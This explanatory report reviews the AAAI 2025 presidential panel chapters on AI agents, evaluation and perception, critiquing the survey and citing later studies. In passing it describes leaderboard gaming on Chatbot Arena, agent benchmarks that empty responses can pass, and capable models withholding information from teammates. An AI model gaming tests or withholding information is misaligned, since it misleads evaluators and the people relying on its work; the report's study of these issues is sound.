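# The AAAI 2025 report on AI agents, AI evaluation, and perception versus reality

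## How the report was made and what its survey can show

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report of 17 short chapters on the state of artificial intelligence (AI) research and its open problems. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research led the work and announced the report at the association's 2025 conference, as her term as AAAI president ended. Senior researchers wrote the chapters, and each chapter ends with a summary of how people in the AAAI community answered a questionnaire on its topic. Three chapters cover AI agents, the evaluation of AI systems, and the gap between what people believe about AI and what it can do.

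AAAI is a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979 and formerly called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It organises conferences, publishes their proceedings and a quarterly magazine, and includes public understanding of AI among its goals. It told the US government in *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025) that it had more than 8,000 members across universities, companies and government.

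Rossi's introduction describes a field changing faster than its members could follow. More researchers were moving to companies, which had the hardware. The number of papers was straining peer review, and press and social media were carrying contradictory accounts of what AI could do. She wanted a structured picture of where research was heading. AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, gave a simpler reason in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026): AI was getting a lot of media attention again, and it seemed a good time to point out how much research remained to be done. AAAI is a society of researchers and has a stake in that message, which matters when judging the report's conclusions that more research is needed. AAAI had also convened a presidential panel in 2008–2009, on long-term AI futures and the possible loss of human control. Seven of its members, including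 both cochairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, served again in 2025.

### The panel and its chapters

Rossi chose 24 researchers to work with her, and another 15 people each helped with one chapter. Most of the 40 held university posts. The listed employers include IBM, Microsoft, Sony, Google and NVIDIA but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so the panel judged some of the best-known commercial systems largely from outside the firms that built them.

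The work ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online. The whole panel held monthly calls, the chapter teams held their own, and everyone met in person for a full day in January 2025. Some of the text is older than the publication date suggests. The agents chapter, for example, includes a remark that it was being written in late 2024. According to a notice at the front, the findings are the opinions of the panel members and do not represent their institutions or companies.

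At about the same time, a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that promotes computing research, gathered expert opinion on what might come next in AI by holding roundtables, at first with AAAI Fellows. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) describes this process and presents six possible directions under the authors' own names. A roundtable lets people question each other's reasons. AAAI's survey reached far more people but collected mostly ticked boxes and some written comments.

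Rossi's panel wrote for policy makers, funders, journalists and the general public as well as for researchers, and deliberately kept the text non-technical. The three chapters are brief as a result. Each is four pages long, with only about two pages of argument, and the agents chapter cites just three works. Much of the content is assertion by people who know the field well, so readers who want the evidence have to look elsewhere.

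All 17 chapters follow a common plan, described in *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025): main takeaways, context and history, current state and trends, research challenges, and community opinion. The perception chapter varies slightly, going straight from history to challenges. Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, now AAAI's president-elect, chaired the chapter on agents. Karen Myers of the research institute SRI International chaired the evaluation chapter, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired the perception chapter. Ellison said in May 2026 that the report was unfinished and that AAAI planned to add chapters. Panel members have also discussed their topics on video, as Brooks and Thomas Dietterich did in AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel AI perception versus reality video discussion*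 (2026).

Readers of the chapters need to know a few terms. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Today's chatbots run on LLMs. Generative AI is a wider class that includes AI that produces text, images, code or other content. An agent is a system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf by choosing and taking actions with some autonomy. For example, a chatbot can describe flights to a traveller, while an agent might search for flights, compare prices and book one. The idea of an agent is much older than the LLM, and since about 1990 researchers have studied multi-agent systems, in which several agents cooperate, negotiate or compete. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. HumanEval, for example, tests how well a model writes code.

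### Who answered the survey

AAAI's office staff prepared the questionnaire and sent it out, and 475 people responded. Rossi wrote that she wanted the opinion of the entire AAAI community, and Jensen and colleagues describe the respondents as AAAI members. If all 475 were members, they made up a little under 6% of the membership. Rossi's introduction does not give the response rate or the survey dates, or compare respondents with non-respondents.

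Of the respondents, 67% (about 318 people) were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% (about 90) with corporate research. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

The academic majority may mirror AAAI's membership, or academics may be more likely to answer surveys. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers' immigration preferences, offers some evidence of the second effect. It looked up 446 people who had not replied and found that respondents were more likely to work in academia, a skew it called common in surveys of AI talent. None of the three AAAI chapters separates its answers by employer, so readers cannot tell whether the 90 or so corporate researchers, some of them presumably closer to the commercial systems in question, answered differently from the academics.

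Respondents also chose which themes to answer, so the percentages within each theme are based on well under 475 people. In the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, Brooks reports that 36% of respondents chose his theme, which is about 171 people (0.36 × 475), or between 169 and 173 allowing for rounding. About 147 people (31%) chose embodied AI, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning.

Dignum and Wooldridge don't give the share of respondents who answered the agents theme, but they print most of their percentages to two decimals, which is precise enough to infer a likely head count. The smallest group that can produce their figure of 29.34% is 167 people (49 out of 167). The same group size yields 68.86% (115 people), 59.88% (100 people) and four more of the chapter's figures. Of all group sizes up to 475, only 167 and its double, 334, fit all seven figures, and 334 would require all seven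 counts to be even. So about 167 people, or 35% of respondents, probably answered the agents theme. One figure in the chapter, 42.33%, does not fit 167 but does fit 69 out of 163, which would result if four people skipped that question. The chapter gives no count to check these inferences against. Myers rounds the evaluation percentages to whole numbers, so the same method can't be used there.

How far these groups overlap is also unknown. The people who answered on agents may be largely different from those who answered on perception, so anyone comparing percentages across the two chapters may be comparing different sets of people.

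### Why self-selection matters more than sample size

The margin of error used in opinion polls doesn't apply to this survey, because it measures only the error from random sampling, and people chose whether to open the survey and then which themes to answer. For a random sample of 171 people, the usual 95% margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25/171), or about 7.5 percentage points either way, which would be tolerable.

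Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites a warning from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. AAPOR's *Understanding a credibility interval* explains that this is because conclusions from a random sample need no explicit model linking the sample to the population. Conclusions from a sample of volunteers do need such a model, and Rossi describes none.

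A hypothetical example shows how large this problem can be. Suppose AAAI has 8,000 members, half of whom think the public overrates AI. Suppose also that members who hold this view are more likely to respond, so 3% of them answer the perception theme, compared with 1% of the other members. The survey then collects 120 answers from the first group and 40 from the second, and the published result is 75% when the true share is 50%. With ten times as many members and the same response rates, there would be 1,600 answers and the result would still be 75%, though with a smaller margin of error.

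Real surveys go wrong in this way. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with the official vaccination records for May to September 2021. The larger survey, a nonprobability sample with a median of 25,000 responses, overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 37 points on average. The smaller survey, a designed survey with a median of 2,700 responses, was off by 14 points.

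AAAI's low response is not unusual for a survey of AI researchers, but its respondents picked their themes by name, while two other surveys told people little about the topic before they decided to take part. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) emailed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2022 and told them only that the survey had to do with AI. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation ended up in the sample, 582 people, but someone with strong feelings about machine consciousness had no special reason to open the email. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also limited the clues to its content. It got answers from 15% of those contacted, then checked for response bias and found none that would change the results much.

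There is a case for letting respondents choose which topics they answer on, since people who work on agents know more about agents, and a question put to everyone also collects guesses. *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, asked its 53 respondents to stick to areas that matched their expertise. The researchers hoped that this would even out any favouritism towards people's own fields, but they could not confirm whether there was any because the answers were anonymous. AAAI's design has the same weakness, and a larger sample, such as the more than 4,000 AI researchers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), would not have removed it.

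### What the percentages can bear

Pew Research Center (2025) cautioned that its survey of AI experts represents only the views of those who responded. Strictly speaking, the same caution applies to the AAAI percentages. They still show that a good many working researchers hold a particular view, which is useful evidence against any claim that the field is unanimous.

One can also calculate how uneven the response would have to be to overturn a result. If a share *p* of the membership holds a view, and those who hold it are *k* times as likely to answer as the rest, the survey will show a share of *kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*), so the odds in the survey are the true odds multiplied by *k*. On the perception theme, 79% rejected the statement that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. If the membership were in fact evenly split, people who reject the statement would have to be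 nearly four times as likely to answer as everyone else to produce that result (0.79/0.21 ≈ 3.8). That is a large difference, but possible for a theme that only about 2% of the membership answered. On the agents theme, 51.5% judged multi-agent uses of LLMs essential for sustainable AI, and an evenly split membership would produce that result if people who hold this view were just 6% more likely to answer. The large majorities are therefore decent evidence of which way opinion leans, though not of its exact size, while the narrow ones show only that members disagree.

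The survey's questions on each theme begin by asking how relevant the theme is to the respondent's own research. Large shares say it is relevant, including 72% for perception versus reality. But respondents had chosen the theme from a list, so a high share was nearly guaranteed, and it is almost no evidence of how many AI researchers work on the subject.

The survey's wording is a separate source of distortion. One question, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", presupposes that there is a mismatch and that it does harm. Dietterich, a member of the panel and a former AAAI president, has raised the same objection to other people's work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

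The panel was not always careful about whose opinion it was reporting. Myers writes of "respondents", and Brooks warns that his respondents are self-selected. But the chapter on factuality attributes its result to over 75% of "the AAAI community", when the figure can only describe those who answered. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further and credited its headline finding to a panel of hundreds of AI researchers. The panel had only 25 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents who did not write the chapters or approve their recommendations.

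## The chapter on AI agents

Dignum and Wooldridge, who chaired the AAAI chapter on agents, both work in multi-agent systems. So do the two researchers who helped them, Yoav Shoham of Stanford University and Carles Sierra of the Spanish National Research Council. Most of the chapter is a history of that field.

### Thirty years of agents before LLMs

The field began in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when two groups of researchers arrived at similar questions. Roboticists wanted to combine planning, reasoning, learning and vision in one working machine. Researchers in distributed AI wanted several programs to solve a problem together by sharing information and dividing the tasks. By the mid-1990s, a common idea had emerged of a partly autonomous program that pursues one user's goals and may encounter programs that pursue other people's.

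Those goals can conflict. If a traveller's program is looking for the cheapest seat on a flight and the airline's program is trying to sell at the highest price, neither can succeed just by planning well. Researchers therefore tried to give agents social skills such as cooperation, negotiation and argument, along with a theory of mind, meaning a model of what others believe and want. Most AI research at the time focused on the components of individual intelligence. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, quotes a 1995 definition of an intelligent agent by Wooldridge and a colleague. Its key properties were acting without direct supervision, responding to changes, taking the initiative and interacting with others. From 1996 a body called FIPA issued technical standards for messages between agents, and in 2002 several meetings merged into the field's main conference, AAMAS.

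Early research on agents relied mostly on theories of planning. In the early 2000s, the dominant approach became game theory, the mathematics economists use to model self-interested parties. Researchers used it to design auctions for scarce resources, study bargaining between programs, and work out how agents should form teams and share the gains.

By about 2010–15 the field had plenty of theory and few applications. Dignum and Wooldridge list some exceptions. US airports and ports adopted security games, which use game theory to decide where to put scarce guards and patrols. Agent-based models, which simulate many individual decision-makers, became more popular after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the COVID-19 pandemic. High-frequency trading programs, which carry out most trades on the world's markets, are a weaker example, because Dignum and Wooldridge call them a multi-agent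 system without showing that the field's research produced them. Siri and Alexa also draw partly on 1990s work on agents, but they talk to people, not to other agents.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error alongside each other, grew into the largest area of the field. Dignum and Wooldridge see no clear vision, direction or application in it. They suspect it grew partly because the experiments are quick and need no expensive hardware. Then LLMs arrived, and by late 2024 many startups were hoping to sell agents built on them.

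### What the chairs warned about

Dignum and Wooldridge wrote that the current way of turning LLMs into agents "may lead to overly complex and unnecessary architectures" and heavy computing costs. But they also suggested that a multi-agent approach to developing and using LLMs might be a sustainable way to combine different techniques. They gave no example of a good or bad system, so it is hard to tell from the chapter how much complexity they would consider useful.

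They also judged that the field had not fully achieved its original aims, including robust, autonomous multi-agent systems capable of complex coordination and long-term reasoning. They said it was unclear how much the new wave of agent-building drew on earlier work.

They set three research challenges:

- Find out what is gained and lost by putting agents based on generative AI into multi-agent systems, and improve collaboration without disrupting what already works.
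- Study how LLM-powered agents can improve negotiation and decision-making in changing environments while staying safe and ethically aligned.
- Develop architectures that include LLM-driven agents and remain scalable, transparent and computationally efficient.

These are broad enough to cover most research on the subject, and none comes with a test of success.

### What respondents thought of LLM agents

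Of the respondents, 68.86% saw potential for multi-agent systems built on LLMs in solving problems together, 54.49% in sharing out decisions among several agents, and 41.32% in simulating social behaviour. Their main concerns were a mismatch between an LLM's general knowledge and what a particular system needs (59.88%), the difficulty of interpreting what the models do (59.28%) and security (50.90%). LLMs were the technique respondents used most often in their agents, but only 29.34% reported using them, so many of these opinions came from people who were not yet building such agents.

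Dignum and Wooldridge present two further results as a debate, but both favour multi-agent LLM designs. 51.5% of respondents considered these designs essential for sustainable AI, and 42.33% disagreed that they introduce unnecessary complexity. The same person could have given both answers. The chapter does not report how many respondents agreed with the criticism, which is the figure needed to measure opposition. It could be anything up to 57.67%, depending on how many were neutral.

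In the written comments, several respondents complained of too much emphasis on LLMs and asked whether they were essential or just a current trend. Many wanted systems in which LLMs are one component among several. Respondents also disagreed about whether the benefits of LLMs justify their computing costs, though Dignum and Wooldridge give no percentages on this.

### The chairs' later papers

Virginia Dignum developed the argument with Frank Dignum, also of Umeå University, in *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025). They list ten concepts from multi-agent research and judge how far today's LLM agents use each one. They rate six as missing or nearly missing: explicit beliefs and goals, incentive design, negotiation, social norms, trust and reputation, and voting. They find the other four only in weak form: communication protocols, joint planning, game theory, and theory of mind.

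In one of their examples, two agents book a trip, one handling the flight and the other the hotel. The flight agent finds no seat on the planned return date and extends the stay by a day. The hotel agent then has to extend its booking, or find another hotel if the first is full that night. Somebody also has to explain the change to the traveller or ask permission. To manage this, each agent needs to know which parts of the plan depend on its own. Dignum and Dignum argue that LLM agents usually lack a shared model of these dependencies and coordinate by exchanging text, which makes the outcome hard to predict or check.

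The older approach can also prevent runaway searches. In a belief–desire–intention design, the program stores its beliefs, goals and commitments separately. A flight-booking agent built this way can search every route within a set corridor and then give up, so it will not send someone from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. Dignum and Dignum recommend starting with a traditional agent and using LLMs for specific tasks, with the traditional agent checking the results. The proposal is reasonable, but they did not build or test it. They also admit that their own community failed to communicate its work.

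Wooldridge took up the theme as a co-author of a position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that many so-called multi-agent systems are little more than several LLM calls joined by a script, or a majority vote. They identify four gaps:

- Developers train LLMs to answer users, not to cooperate or compete with other agents.
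- Researchers build test environments around text and LLMs, which leaves little room for other kinds of agent.
- Agents mostly take turns or run in parallel, when real agents would act at unpredictable times, and they communicate in ambiguous everyday language.
- Researchers report surprising group behaviour without defining or measuring it.

The paper supports this by counting publications. Among 112 papers on benchmarks and evaluation, most of those that described their environment used text. Only 22 works explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously, compared with a list of more than 1,400 papers on LLM agents. Of more than 60 papers on emergent behaviour, only a few defined a clear way to measure it. The counts are good evidence that researchers were neglecting these subjects, but not that the neglect makes systems perform worse. The paper also includes the obvious objection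 that a central program handing out the work may be all that most practical applications need.

Botti, who was not on the AAAI panel, independently made the same complaint about reinventing old ideas. The complaint had lost some force by late 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), covers belief–desire–intention agents and the history of multi-agent simulation. Wooldridge himself sounded warmer in a May 2026 keynote. In its abstract, he still called agentic AI one of the most hyped areas of a hyped technology, but wrote that LLMs had given "new life to our old dream" (Wooldridge, 2026, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*). He said that Google DeepMind's co-Scientist, a research assistant built as a team of specialised agents, has exactly the structure his field envisaged decades ago. In a video the following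 month, he discussed the chapter with Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Kartik Talamadupula of Oracle. Their topics included what is really different about modern agents (Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*).

### One agent or several, at the same cost

Whether a team of agents is needlessly complex is something researchers can test, provided that they give the team and the single agent the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the models alone and in four kinds of team:

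- independent, where agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them;
- centralised, where one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work and combines the results;
- decentralised, where all the agents debate with each other;
- hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

Prompts, tools and computing budgets stayed the same, so the members of a team had to share the budget that the single agent had to itself. Six sets of tasks brought the total to 260 combinations. The table shows the single agent's average score and how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did relative to it.

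| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
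| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

On average the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agents, but the results varied so much that the average is nearly useless. They depended most on whether the work could be split up. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Making a wall in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent, and used up its budget on messages.

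Kim and colleagues also tried to predict when a team helps. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*p*, where *p* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *p* ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that score, extra agents tend to make results worse. The 45% figure is very uncertain because it depends on the 0.040, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. A low score doesn't guarantee a gain either, as the web and command-line results show.

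The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). In that version, Kim and colleagues reported that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of validation cases, all of which came from the software and command-line tasks. They called the threshold a practical rule, not a universal principle.

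So the warning about needless complexity was sound for many tasks, and it applies to more of them as single models improve. The cost warning also holds up. Kim and colleagues reported that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that LLMs process) as a single agent for the same performance. But financial analysis is a large exception, and the experiment used teams of at most four agents and models that newer ones have since replaced. It also held spending fixed, so a company that cares more about speed or quality than about cost might still want a team.

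### Agents that have to cooperate

Even teams of agents with a common goal often fail because their members do not work well together. Kim and colleagues classified errors using MAST, a scheme that lists 14 ways in which multi-agent LLM systems fail. It groups them into poor task specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. Annotators using MAST agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement). La Malfa and colleagues cite the MAST finding that misalignment and poor coordination between agents accounted for 37% of failures.

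More capable models do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested eight LLMs that were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to test whether the models were unable to cooperate or just didn't. Several capable models were withholding information, although they gained nothing by keeping it. Explicit communication protocols roughly doubled the performance of the models that lacked the ability to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped with those that withheld information. Protocols and incentives are both on Dignum and Dignum's list, and this paper is better evidence for their usefulness than anything in the chairs' own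 papers.

Other experiments have had similar results. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which AAAI panel member Eric Horvitz co-wrote, found that models that do well alone often do worse when they have to collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

These agents were all supposed to share the same goals, but the founders of multi-agent systems had a harder case in mind, in which agents work for different people and keep some information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures in that setting with those in MAST, which came from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Some failures have no counterpart in MAST because they arise only when agents have separate users, private information or separate computing environments.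 The same action can also serve one user loyally and be a failure for another. Conflicting goals are an old problem, and in late 2026 researchers were still cataloguing the ways LLM agents fail to handle them.

### Longer tasks

The chairs' doubts about long-term reasoning have held up least well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on roughly half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. The model may finish those tasks much faster than the expert, or fail at them in minutes.

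When the AAAI report came out in March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A model released two and a half months earlier had a horizon of about five hours. The earlier trend was slower. In its original data, METR (2026) had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew slightly more than threefold a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Dignum and Dignum still listed long tasks as an open problem in November 2025, which is out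 of date for software work with checkable answers.

The individual estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that long tasks are scarce and expensive to calibrate. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. But this uncertainty can't account for the growth, because even the bottom of that interval is about five times the horizon of March 2025.

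Progress on checkable tasks is also weak evidence of progress on work that depends on judgment. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. And a time horizon is defined by a 50% success rate, which is too low for a task like booking flights and far short of the robustness that Dignum and Wooldridge listed among their field's original aims.

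## The chapter on AI evaluation

Most of the evidence on LLM agents comes from benchmarks. The comparison of single agents with teams used six of them, and METR's time horizons depend on a set of timed tasks. In AAAI's chapter on evaluation, Karen Myers warns that such tests can show little about a product in use. She accepts that benchmarks reveal what models can and can't do and give researchers a principled measure of progress. But she argues that the field, while testing algorithms and models well, neglects whole systems, along with the places where they run and the people who use them.

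### Why AI is hard to test

Engineers can test a payroll program by checking that it produces the figure its specification requires for a given salary and tax code. Myers gives three reasons why AI needs more than this. First, AI is too general to test exhaustively. Nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot, so testers have to decide how much testing is enough. Second, some systems change their behaviour while running, so someone has to keep checking them after release. Third, people often use AI interactively, so the result also depends on the user.

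Changing behaviour is a problem even for systems that have stopped training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that works out the rules of unfamiliar games while its underlying model stays the same. The agent saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files and uses them later, so two copies of the same model can act differently if their notes differ.

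### The case against relying on benchmarks

Myers names six benchmarks: GLUE, ARC-AGI and MMLU for general abilities, MATH for mathematics, HumanEval for coding and GPQA for logic. The last description is wrong, because GPQA asks graduate-level science questions. The slip is small, but researchers worry about this kind of mismatch between a test's label and its content when they discuss construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

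Myers's main objection is that a benchmark score is a proxy for an ability and depends on the context of the test. A model that answers medical exam questions correctly may still do badly with a worried patient who leaves out half the symptoms. Benchmarks also largely ignore real settings and users. Developers may overfit a model, tuning it to a test without improving it elsewhere. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can turn a reasoning test into a memory test. She sums up the danger with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

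The chapter cites nine works, and none of them measures how common contamination or overfitting is.

### What else to test

Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that summarises a patient's records before each appointment. Myers's dimensions of evaluation would lead the hospital to ask questions like these:

| Dimension | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Capability | Does the summary include every current drug and allergy, for all kinds of patients? |
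| Transparency | Can the doctor see which record each statement came from? |
| Directability | Can a kidney specialist make the assistant put kidney results first? |
| Combined human-system performance | Do doctors make better decisions with the assistant than without it? |
| Law and ethics | Does it comply with health-data law and work equally well for different groups of patients? |
| Privacy and security | Could it leak another patient's details, or could an attacker distort its summaries? |
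| Cost | How much does each summary cost to produce? |

Myers treats transparency and directability as parts of usability. She also points to frameworks that organisations can use for some of these checks, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST.

A model's test score predicts combined performance less well than it predicts any other dimension. Say doctors reading the records themselves miss 3% of dangerous drug interactions, and the assistant misses 5% whether or not the doctors also read the records. If doctors keep reading as carefully as before, and the two make mistakes independently, together they will miss only 0.15% of interactions (0.03 × 0.05). If the doctors trust the summary and stop reading, they will miss 5%, which is worse than having no assistant.

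Myers calls for a science of evaluation and sets five challenges:

- Monitor systems that stay in use for a long time, especially if their behaviour changes.
- Develop ways to evaluate the safety of agents that act in the world.
- Make machine learning models more transparent.
- Develop methods that directly test how people engage with AI, as the Turing test did.
- Understand the trade-offs between dimensions, such as whether greater transparency justifies a higher cost.

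The Turing test is a poor model for evaluating AI in the hospital. Although it has a person talk with a machine, it measures whether the machine can pass for human, while the hospital needs to know whether the machine helps.

### What respondents thought of evaluation

In the survey, 75% of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems is impeding research, while 8% disagreed and 17% were neutral. The wording presupposes that rigour is lacking, but the majority is large. If only half the membership agreed, those members would have to be three times as likely to respond as the rest to produce this result.

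Respondents differed on the biggest challenge in evaluating AI systems: 40% chose a lack of suitable methods, 26% the systems' black-box nature, and 18% the cost or time. About 90% spent more than a tenth of their working time on evaluation, and 30% spent more than three tenths. Myers takes this as a sign that evaluation is a burden, but it could equally mean that running experiments is a large part of AI research.

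A smaller majority, 58%, agreed that organisations will be reluctant to deploy AI without more compelling evaluation methods, while about 17% disagreed. Myers suggests that the two results together show a concern that organisations are rushing applications into use without suitable checks. She acknowledges that this reading assumes the lack of rigour in research carries over to applications.

Even with that assumption, the inference is weak. Someone worried that organisations are rushing would presumably agree that evaluation lacks rigour and disagree that organisations will hold back. Only about 17% disagreed with the second statement, so at most about 17% can have given both answers. At least 33% agreed with both statements (75 + 58 − 100, if the same people answered both). Organisations may well be rushing, but this survey doesn't show that respondents think so.

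Myers's suggestions for reducing the burden include sharing more datasets and building more community benchmarks. These would save effort, but they are in tension with her warnings, because a test is more likely to end up in training data the more widely it circulates.

### A leaderboard as a target

The clearest later evidence for Goodhart's law comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Because visitors can ask anything, the test should be hard to memorise. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a paper from March 2025, warned that models could still overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

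A month later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is noise, well within the margins of error of about 21 points either way, but a company that can discard low scores can benefit from it. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues entered two different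 versions of another model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

They also tested whether training on data from the site helps. They trained three versions of one small model, changing only the share of Arena data, and compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena questions. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether any improvement was general.

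| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. This is good evidence that a company with more Arena data can gain on the leaderboard without a general improvement. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of the data. However, people might prefer the new answers for good reasons that MMLU doesn't measure. An LLM also judged the answers in this experiment. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this.

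The test also had some contamination, even though it gets new questions every day. About 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### Faults in the tests themselves

A test can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, since agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524) in a sample of 46 papers reviewed by two experts.

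One of the paper's examples is the AIME, a mathematics competition that is a sound exam for students but can be a poor benchmark for LLMs. Students take it without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore won't predict how well it handles large numbers, which LLMs have struggled with.

Agent benchmarks have more ways to go wrong, because the tester has to build an environment and judge whatever the agent does in it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular ones. In seven, an agent could succeed without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring that could misjudge whether the agent had completed the task. All ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

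The airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. An agent that returned empty responses passed those tasks, so it scored 38% overall and outperformed an agent built on GPT-4o. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks. Zhu and colleagues also criticised SWE-bench Verified, one of the six task sets in the comparison of agents and teams, because its tests let some incorrect software fixes pass.

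These findings support Myers's diagnosis and also show a worse problem than she described. She worried mainly about whether a good score would carry over to real use, but for several agent benchmarks it was doubtful whether a good score meant the agent had succeeded even on the test.

### ARC-AGI from 3% to 100%

Benchmarks can become outdated quickly, as ARC-AGI did. It consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, and its designers wanted tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Myers cites the 2019 original, now called ARC-AGI-1. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, ten entries from June to November 2026 all score 98.5% on it, so it can no longer rank the best models. MMLU is in a similar position, as LLMs score above 90% on many of its subjects, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

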